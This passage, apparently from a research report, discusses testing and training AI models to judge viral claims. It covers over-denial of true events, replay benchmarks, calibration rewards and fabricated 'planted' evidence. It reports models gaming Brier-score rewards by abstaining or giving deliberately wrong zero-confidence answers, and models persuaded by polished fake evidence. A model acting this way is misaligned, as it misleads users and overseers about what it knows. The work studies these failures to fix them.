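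The effects of prompts also varied with the documents. Stating the rule without asking for reasoning cut Haiku's over-closure rate by two thirds on the invented records, but on the real title lists it reduced the share of selections that Haiku identified as incomplete from 20% to 3%. The same prompt made Qwen answer "unknown" to every question about titles, even when it had the complete lists.

The models did much better when a document included a notice that it was incomplete, as the summary at the start of official US drug labels does. With the rule and reasoning, the three models correctly answered "unknown" for 85% to 100% of these summaries. Developers could add a similar notice to search results, such as "this index contains few Indonesian newspapers". All three models are small, so the strongest current assistants may do better.

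### What a test with two labels leaves out

CROWN-QA accepts only "no" and "unknown" as answers, which makes it a poor model for viral claims in one respect. The web is never a complete record of events, so the benchmark's rule would require an assistant to answer "unknown" even to a claim that a capital city was destroyed last week. Training an assistant on this rule alone would teach it never to treat silence as refutation.

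The rule also treats all partial records alike. CROWN-QA's answer is "unknown" whether a record contains 99% of all events of the claimed kind or only 5%, but an assistant that doesn't find the claimed event in the 99% record should usually answer "false".

A model that says "no" because a paper isn't in a highlights digest has made an over-closure error even if the paper doesn't exist. Counting these errors is useful for testing reasoning, but it doesn't show how often a model would commit wrongful dismissal by telling users that a real event was false. The benchmark also can't measure wrongful acceptance, because the item is always missing from the record.

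### Verdicts without evidence

The main experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, from November 2026, tested whether models would still reach a verdict without the evidence for it. It used 300 real claims, with evidence that annotators had collected from professional fact-checks. The annotators had rated 105 claims as supported, 105 as refuted, 45 as lacking enough evidence and 45 as having conflicting evidence, so always giving the same answer would score at most 35%. The models couldn't search and had to rely on at least eight short passages for each claim. These included the annotators' evidence in one condition, while in the other every passage came from a different claim on a related topic.

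Without the evidence, a model should normally answer "not enough information". The 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 still returned a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, 32 of them "refuted". The 27-billion-parameter version did so on 21, with 14 "refuted". The sample had equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, so its mix can't explain why the models returned "refuted" more often than "supported".

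Many of these verdicts were nevertheless correct. The smaller model matched the annotators' verdict in 27 of 43 cases, and the larger model did so in 17 of 21. Some passages may have been relevant by chance, and the models may have remembered some claims from training. A test that checks only the verdict would count these answers as successes, so testers should also check the reason the assistant gives.

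One example came from a more elaborate procedure, in which some copies of the smaller model proposed quotations and another audited them. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the unrelated passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. A proposing copy quoted this as evidence against the claim, the auditing copy agreed, and the procedure returned "refuted". This error came from misusing an irrelevant passage, and the study doesn't show how many of the other refutations came from treating silence as evidence.

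A test needs conditions both with and without evidence, because either one alone would favour a model that is too cautious or too quick to decide. The larger model did better without evidence. But when evidence was available, it answered "not enough information" 151 times and got 156 claims right, while the smaller model gave that answer 93 times and got 186 right.

### What audits of false claims cannot show

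Journalists and fact-checkers have also tested the assistants that people use. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots debunked most of the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

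Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published a less favourable audit the same month. Since February, its reporters had put neutrally worded questions to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing a fact-check, and again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in five months. In most of these, a model accepted something false, such as by describing an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Every model that made the Ryanair mistake corrected it after the fact-check appeared, but two Gemini models continued to say that a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real.

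OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact tested the models through developer tools, which differ from the consumer products. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors it found.

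Neither audit can show how often assistants wrongly dismiss true claims. An assistant that called every story false would get a perfect score on a test containing only false stories, and ChatGPT's denial of Nicolás Maduro's capture would not have lowered its score on such a test. Full Fact did find a few wrongful dismissals. Grok said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, and Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. But an audit that includes few true claims will find few of these errors, even if assistants make them often.

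Audits like these can also reward changes that make an assistant less useful. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025, while their rate of repeating false claims almost doubled, to 35%. NewsGuard attributes this to the chatbots' use of web search, which exposed them to unreliable sources. A company could improve its chatbot's score by making it decline or deny more often, and the audit would not measure how many true stories it then rejected.

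### A replay test

A better test would include true and false claims that sound equally dramatic. If the true ones were mostly dull and the false ones mostly sensational, an assistant could score well by denying anything sensational, and would then deny a true report that a president had been captured. The developer should collect claims while they are spreading, before anyone knows which are true, and label them later. People who don't know which claims are true can rate how dramatic each one sounds. The developer can then pair, for example, a real fire that closed an airport with an invented fire at an airport of similar size in the same region.

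Some of the true events should come from fire brigades' logs or rescue agencies' records, so that the test includes events no newspaper reported.

All the claims should date from several months after the latest stated cutoff of any model in the test, since models sometimes have information about later events. As a further check, the developer can run the models without search and make them choose between "true" and "false". Since half of the claims are true, the models should get about 50% right. If they get 65%, they are probably using clues in the wording, and the developer should replace the pairs whose wording reveals the answer.

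The developer then saves what a search could have found one hour, one day and one month after each post. The pages have to be saved at those times because newspapers edit their articles and search engines reorder their results. The study of facts that changed after the models' cutoffs returned the same ten results for every query, which is simple, but means an assistant gains nothing by searching in the right language. A better method would be to save a large collection of pages from national and local outlets and let each assistant search it with its own queries. During the replay, the system prompt gives the date and time of the saved pages, and the assistant has no access to the live web.

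The saved pages also show how much an assistant could have known. Suppose that after one hour they contain credible reports of 12 out of 60 real stabbings in small towns. Even a perfect search of those pages would find reports of only 20% of the stabbings (d = 0.2), so an assistant that found nothing about the other 48 would have no good reason to call those claims false.

The replay can use CROWN-QA's method of changing only the coverage. The assistant judges the same report of a massacre twice, with the same empty search results. A separate page shows that the region's phone networks are working normally in one version and down in the other. An assistant that gives the same probability both times is ignoring coverage. The developer can also make some searches return an error, to check that the assistant doesn't report a failed search as one that found no news.

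### Scoring the replay

The table shows invented results for two assistants that each judged 100 true and 100 false claims. For simplicity, they could answer only "true", "unverified" or "false". The last column assumes that 20% of the claims users ask about are true.

| Time after the post | Assistant | 100 true claims: called true / unverified / false | 100 false claims: called true / unverified / false | Chance that a claim it calls false is true |
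|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | A | 20 / 5 / 75 | 3 / 5 / 92 | 17% |
| One hour | B | 20 / 76 / 4 | 3 / 67 / 30 | 3% |
| One day | A | 60 / 5 / 35 | 3 / 4 / 93 | 9% |
| One day | B | 60 / 34 / 6 | 3 / 27 / 70 | 2% |
| One month | A | 80 / 4 / 16 | 2 / 3 / 95 | 4% |
| One month | B | 80 / 15 / 5 | 2 / 10 / 88 | 1% |

The two assistants confirm the same number of true claims and wrongly accept the same number of false ones, but they differ in what they do when they find nothing. After one hour, A wrongly dismisses 75 of the 100 true claims and B only 4. Yet A would score 92% and B 30% on an audit made up only of false claims. On a test where 90% of claims are false, A would score 85% and B 29%.

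The last column explains why B is the better assistant. After one hour, A tells users that 75% of true claims and 92% of false claims are false. If 20% of claims are true, the share of its "false" verdicts that are wrong is

0.20 × 0.75 / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.92) ≈ 17%.

This is far above the 5% limit for a plain "false" suggested in "Choosing between false, unverified and probably false". A's verdicts don't meet that limit until some time after the first day, when most users have stopped asking. With that section's penalties of 20 for a wrongful dismissal and 1 for "unverified", A loses about 305 points per hundred claims after one hour and B loses about 85. Wrongful acceptances would add the same amount to both. Penalties like these can also serve as rewards in training (see "How to train the skill without training reflexive denial").

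The assistants should also give a probability for each claim, so that the developer can check their calibration. If an assistant is well calibrated, about one in ten of the claims it gives a 10% chance will turn out to be true. Half of the claims in the replay are true, but only an assumed 20% of those users ask about are, so the developer should weight each true claim by 0.4 and each false one by 1.6. How confident an assistant sounds can't replace this check. Qazi (2025) tested models on fact-checking, including claims from after their cutoffs, and found that smaller models were highly confident, more so than larger ones, but less accurate. The gaps in performance were largest for languages other than English and for claims from the Global South, so the developer should also report results by language and region.

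The developer can score change over time by following each claim through the three replays. B left 76 true claims unverified after an hour but only 15 after a month, as it should when reports appear. A stopped denying at least 59 true claims over the same period, so it would have had to withdraw at least 59 denials. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a related test in which its team asked live chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. However, most of the questions concerned lasting matters such as voter ID, while a viral claim can change status within an hour.

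An assistant's answer can also change for no good reason. In one of the earlier experiments by Pavlíček and colleagues, reordering the passages changed whether the model was right on ten of 100 claims. The developer should therefore run each replay several times with the same saved pages, and treat a difference as a real change only if it is larger than the variation among those runs.

A hundred true claims would be too few for a final decision. With 4 wrongful dismissals out of 100, B's actual rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. A developer would need roughly 550 true claims per assistant to reliably distinguish one that wrongly dismisses 4% of them from one that wrongly dismisses 8%.

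## How to train the skill without training reflexive denial

In the replay, Assistant A wrongly dismissed 75 of 100 true claims an hour after they appeared. Its developer may not have intended this, because ordinary training can teach a model to deny what it can't confirm. Whether it does depends on which claims the model learns from, how graders score its answers, and what evidence comes with each claim.

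### How ordinary training teaches denial

Fact-checks are convenient training data because professionals have already labelled the claims, but fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look doubtful. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) drew on a global database of fact-checks in which more than 75% of claims were rated false or misleading. Astonishing claims that turn out to be true are probably scarce in such data, because journalists report events like the capture of Nicolás Maduro as news and seldom need to fact-check them.

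This imbalance does more damage if the grader gives one point for the right verdict and nothing for any other answer, because "unverified" then earns no more than a mistake. If a claim has a 20% chance of being true and the model has no other information, answering "false" earns 0.8 points on average, so training favours a denial. In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that common training objectives reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Graders who compare whole answers may make things worse by preferring a crisp correction to a hedge, but that is an inference from the general argument.

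Training can teach fact-checking models to ignore missing evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, point out that developers usually train these models on claims paired with the evidence that settles them. The model never sees a claim whose evidence is missing, so it never learns to withhold a verdict. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on FEVER, a collection of claims to be checked against Wikipedia, its accuracy rose from 83% to 96%. They then deleted the sentences the model had cited and asked again. The model lost 44% of its accuracy before the training but only 11% after it, because the trained model nearly always repeated its verdict without the evidence.

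Guo and colleagues tested the misinformation playbook on recent news, which is closer to viral claims than the material used to test the other remedies below. But the playbook changes the model's instructions rather than its training. The evidence for the other remedies comes from related tasks, such as checking claims against Wikipedia or answering trivia questions.

### Removing the evidence

Deng and colleagues' method, REAL, shows the model each claim twice. The first time, the document is complete, and the model should output the verdict and the sentences that support it. The second time, those sentences are missing, and it should output "not enough information". Training penalises the model for repeating its verdict.

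This works only if the shortened document contains no evidence. Otherwise, the model learns to overlook evidence. FEVER's annotators often marked just enough sentences to settle a claim, so Deng and colleagues had three other models look for more and accepted as evidence the sentences that at least two of them chose.

After REAL training, Llama lost 99% of its accuracy when the evidence it cited was removed. This is the desired result, because the model should not keep its original verdict without that evidence. With the evidence present, it was right 95.7% of the time, almost as often as after ordinary training. But on Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims it had not trained on, it scored 74.9% after REAL and 84.5% after ordinary training. Every claim in that test had a true-or-false answer, so REAL may have made the model too ready to answer "not enough information".

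REAL would also teach the wrong lesson about some viral claims, because its training treats "not enough information" as the right answer whenever evidence is missing. As with CROWN-QA's rule, a model trained only this way would never treat an empty web search as refutation. A developer who uses REAL needs to add examples in which missing evidence does refute the claim.

### Teaching what could be known by a given date

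To avoid denials like ChatGPT's about Maduro, a model has to recognise when an event falls outside what it could have learned in training.

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, train a closely related skill, answering as of an earlier date without using later knowledge. For example, a model asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015 should not mention that Elon Musk bought it in 2022. They argue that copying good answers can't teach this, because the same answer may be acceptable for one date and not for another. In their method, temporal critique training, a stronger model reads a question, a date and a candidate answer, explains whether the answer uses anything from after that date, and gives a verdict. The smaller model learns to write these critiques, but when tested it just answers the question.

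Before training, Qwen2.5-7B revealed the later outcome in 76.75% of its answers to questions about single events. Training on model answers reduced this to 35.5%, and training on critiques to 0.75%. The larger Qwen2.5-14B went from 69.8% to 5.8%. A model could also reach low rates by refusing to answer, so they aren't evidence that the answers were useful. But in a second task, writing encyclopedia-style text, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 62% to 66% while the share of facts from after the specified date fell from 22% to 14%. When the critiques covered only whether facts were true, not when they became known, that share stayed at 22%.

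The model in this experiment has to ignore something it knows, while an assistant judging a new viral claim has to notice that it couldn't know whether the claim is true. Both skills involve comparing the date of an event with the date of the information, but Ding and colleagues didn't test whether one carries over to the other. A developer could try this by having the stronger model criticise denials. Its critique of "That didn't happen" might be that the event would have taken place after the cutoff and no search ran, so the answer has no basis.

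### Briefing a model on manipulation

When a model can't check a claim, the persuasion techniques used in it may still provide some information. Guo and colleagues analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and sorted their persuasion techniques into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, fear and conspiracy. They turned the results into a briefing and added a reminder that the use of a persuasion technique doesn't make a claim false.

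The researchers first gave the briefing to GPT-4o-mini, which played various American adults and rated 40 true and 240 false claims about events after its training cutoff. On a scale from 1 to 7, the briefing lowered its average belief in false claims from 3.25 to 2.63 and raised its average belief in true ones from 4.03 to 4.69. Simply asking it to consider accuracy didn't widen the gap between its belief in true claims and its belief in false ones.

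The reminder mattered a great deal for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without it, learning about the techniques lowered the model's belief in true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but did not lower its belief in false ones. The model became more suspicious but no better at telling true claims from false ones, which is how a model learns reflexive denial. With the reminder, it separated true from false claims much better than it had with no briefing.

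Guo and colleagues also tested the briefing on 749 American adults. Their belief in true claims stayed the same, at about 5.1, and their belief in false claims fell by 0.23 points. They did not get better at telling the two apart by a statistically significant amount overall, but they did improve on claims about unfamiliar topics.

Another model wrote all the false claims, while the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources, so the evaluator may have partly learned to recognise machine-written falsehoods. A briefing like this can improve only the prior. It contains nothing about whether a report would exist by now, so an assistant still has to estimate the detection probability, d.

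### A reward that makes "unverified" worth choosing

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, "unverified" earns 0, and a wrong verdict loses k points. If q is the probability that the verdict is right, giving it earns q − k(1 − q) on average. This beats "unverified" when

q − k(1 − q) > 0, or q > k/(1 + k).

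With k = 19, a verdict has a positive expected reward only if it is more than 95% likely to be right. For "false", this means the claim must have less than a 5% chance of being true, the same threshold as in "Choosing between false, unverified and probably false". The thresholds match because subtracting each of that section's penalties (0, 1 and 20) from 1 gives the rewards used here (1, 0 and −19).

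The table shows the average reward for answering "false" to three of the earlier claims. "Unverified" always earns 0.

| Claim, after a search found nothing | Chance that it is true | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire closed a major airport yesterday | 1.3% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| A ferry sank off Sulawesi last night | 7% | 0.93 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| Soldiers killed villagers behind a blackout yesterday | 16% | 0.84 | 0.68 | −2.20 |

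A small penalty is not enough. *TIAR* (2026) notes that TruthRL, an earlier method, used k = 1, which sets the threshold at 50%. An assistant trained that way would still deny the massacre. To include "probably false" as an answer, a developer could give that answer 0.7 points when the claim is false and −7 when it is true. It would then score better on average than "unverified" only when the claim has less than about a 9% chance of being true.

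*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a rescaled version of this reward, warns that the rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of being right accurately. An assistant that overestimates d will still deny true claims, losing 19 points each time, until training corrects the estimate.

### How the reward can fail in training

A common training algorithm can cancel the penalty. It has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of a group's answers to a true claim are "false" and half are "unverified". Their rewards are −19 and 0, which become −1 and +1. With the same split on a false claim, rewards of 1 and 0 become +1 and −1. The 19-point penalty now counts no more than the one-point reward, and the threshold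 falls back to about 50%.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem and removes the division. It also puts the required accuracy in the prompt, so that one model can be bold or cautious on request, and gradually scales down the largest penalties to keep training stable. At a target of 10%, the paper's 4-billion-parameter model declined about 19% of questions and answered 68% of the rest correctly. At a target of 90%, it declined 49% and answered 81% of the rest correctly, so it was more careful but still missed the target. The shortfall was worst on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, where accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the targets. Questions about recent news are probably more like these than like the competition maths problems, on which the model generally met its targets.

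The opposite failure is a model that stops giving verdicts. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a small model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions with a penalty for wrong answers. Within ten training steps, it declined to answer almost all of 500 held-out easy questions, although it still got 94% to 97% of them right when forced to answer. The penalties from the hard questions had weakened its general tendency to answer. It then answered so few questions that it rarely earned the rewards that could have reversed this. Meanwhile, its average reward rose towards zero, which a developer could mistake for progress.

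This collapse can happen when answering everything would lose points on average. With k = 19, it would lose points unless the model is already right on more than 95% of the training claims, which is unlikely for fresh viral claims. Che and colleagues suggest having the model always give an answer and a confidence during training, and applying the threshold only when people use the model.

### Rewarding the probability itself

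A confidence needs its own reward, and the usual choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). If a claim has a probability q of being true and the assistant states c, its average penalty is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = q(1 − q) + (c − q)².

The last term is zero only when c equals q, so stating an honest probability gives the lowest average penalty. For the ferry, which has a 7% chance of having sunk, the average penalty is 0.065 for stating 7%, 0.070 for stating 0% and 0.25 for stating 50%.

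Unlike the reward with k = 19, the Brier score also trains the assistant to distinguish a 16% claim from a 40% one, although both are "unverified". The developer can then change the threshold without retraining, for instance to 0.5% for an evacuation warning. But the Brier score penalizes overconfidence only slightly near 0% and 100%. For the ferry claim, the penalty for stating 0% is only 0.005 more than for the honest answer. The penalty for wrongly choosing "false" under k = 19 is 0.40, which is still about four times as large after adjusting for that reward's 20-point range.

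*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes RLCR, a method from MIT that gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence in its answer. At confidence c, a correct answer earns 2c − c² and a wrong answer loses c². This reward, as He and colleagues show, is twice the average of a rescaled threshold reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Only a twentieth of those thresholds lie above 95%, so RLCR puts little weight on the confidence levels that matter for a plain "false".

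He and colleagues compared their own larger model with the RLCR model. On average across all questions, theirs fell 0.1 percentage points short of the requested accuracy, while the RLCR model fell 2.5 points short. On SimpleQA-Verified, both fell short by about 37 points. The models did not learn from either reward to recognise reliably which facts they lacked.

The point for correctness discourages deliberate wrong answers. If a model can choose its own answer and is scored only on the Brier score, it can avoid a penalty on hard questions by giving an answer that is surely wrong and stating a confidence of zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a small model that abstained on 99% of maths problems after training on the Brier score, up from 3% before. This is less of a problem with viral claims if the assistant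 has to state the probability that the claim is true, since it can't change whether the ferry sank. It can lower its expected penalty by searching better, because q(1 − q) shrinks as the evidence moves q towards 0 or 1.

Researchers have since varied these rewards. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the threshold across a batch of questions to match the user's tolerance for error. The closest work to judging viral claims is on forecasting. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a model trained with accuracy and Brier rewards on tens of thousands of questions generated from the news. Judging a viral claim differs from forecasting, though, because the assistant must judge whether something has already happened and whether anyone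 would have reported it yet.

### A training set built from successive hours

A developer could teach that difference by showing the model the same claim with search results saved at successive times. The table shows examples for a real fire and an invented one at similar airports.

| Time after the post | Real fire: search results | Right answer | Invented fire: search results | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
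| 20 minutes | Nothing | Unverified | Nothing | Unverified |
| 2 hours | A local website quotes an anonymous post | Unverified | Nothing | Unverified |
| 6 hours | The airport and the fire service confirm it | True | Nothing from the airport or the local press | Probably false |
| 1 day | National newspapers report it | True | Still nothing, and flights are leaving normally | False |

The first row is the same for both fires, so a model can't learn to tell them apart at that stage and shouldn't try.

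The reward can determine when the best answer changes from "unverified" to "false", so nobody has to set that point by hand. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 19. Take 1,000 claims about airport fires, 200 of them true. Let d, the probability that a search finds a credible report of a true claim, be 0.5 after an hour and 0.95 after a day, and let the probability of finding such a report for a false claim be 0.05. After an hour, the search finds nothing for 100 true claims and 760 false ones. Answering "false" to all of them scores 760 − 19 × 100, or −1,140 points, so "unverified" is better. After a day, only 10 true claims still have no reports, and answering "false" scores 760 − 190, or 570 points. The same penalty discourages wrongly accepting claims. After an hour, the search has found a credible-looking report for 100 true claims and 40 false ones, so answering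 "true" on that basis alone would score 100 − 19 × 40, or −660 points.

These sums depend on the mix of claims. If half the training claims are true, the developer has to weight them to match the mix users ask about, as in the replay. The training claims should also be about different events from the test claims.

The set also needs pairs that differ only in coverage, like the replay's two versions of the massacre report. If d is 0.95 with the phone networks working and 0.05 with them down, the right answers are "false" and "unverified", respectively. The developer has to calculate these answers, because no real event happens both with and without a blackout. Training on both halves matters because the prompts in CROWN-QA that reduced one error mostly increased the other.

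A model could still learn a shortcut, such as answering "unverified" whenever a page mentions phone networks. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes a precaution against a similar problem. Some of its training questions include an option to abstain, which is right in some cases and wrong in others, so the option's presence doesn't reveal the answer. Notes about coverage should likewise appear with every verdict, including in cases where the networks are down but a credible report still got out. In many pairs, the type of source should imply the coverage, since the models tested on CROWN-QA had the most trouble with that.

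If another model writes the explanations for these examples, it may know how each story ended and use that knowledge. An explanation for the 20-minute row might then call the real fire "likely" even though nothing in the search results supports that. Temporal critique could catch this by checking each explanation against what was known at the time.

Results on evidence removal, calibration rewards and news-based forecasting each support part of this proposed training set, but they don't show that the parts would work together on viral claims.

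### Planted reports

Training a model out of reflexive denial may make it too willing to believe what it finds. REAL, for instance, rewards a model for following the available evidence but gives it no practice in doubting that evidence.

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how easily fabricated evidence persuades models. They generated 4,800 false claims from real news articles. For each claim, one model role drafted supporting evidence, a second criticised whatever looked fake, and a third revised the draft. In one example, a vague comment about an eclipse disrupting phones became a made-up segment on Chile's national broadcaster with interviews of local astronomers.

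Seven models then rated their belief in the claims from 1 to 5. The polished evidence raised their ratings by 93% on average. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91, although the unpolished first drafts of the evidence had slightly lowered it. One model, Qwen-turbo, gave higher ratings when it reasoned step by step. The evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's answers to 800 requests for practical advice, sometimes from advising users to wait for confirmation to advising them to act at once.

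As a defence, Wan and colleagues had another model analyse the purpose of the evidence and add a warning before the first model read it. GPT-5's rating of the subtlest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 with warnings from GPT-4.1, but only to 3.51 with warnings from the weaker Qwen2.5-72B.

All the claims in the study were false, however, so it can't show how often the warnings would make a model reject a true one. The risk looks serious, because the instructions ask for a warning whenever the evidence implies that the claim is true, even if that evidence is a genuine news agency report. Training a model on such warnings could make it act as Grok did when it found real reports of Charlie Kirk's death and explained them away.

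A safer approach is to train on planted and genuine reports that look equally polished, so that the model has to check who else has reported the event. Suppose an unfamiliar website publishes a detailed story about an airport fire, and the story is equally likely to appear whether the fire is real or invented. If the claim had a 20% chance of being true before the story appeared, it still has a 20% chance afterwards. If the airport, the fire service and the news agencies are all still silent a day later, the probability falls to 1.3%, with d at 0.95. One training example could pair the story with that silence, with "false" as the right answer. Another could pair the same story with confirmation from the fire service and a news agency, with "true" as the right answer.
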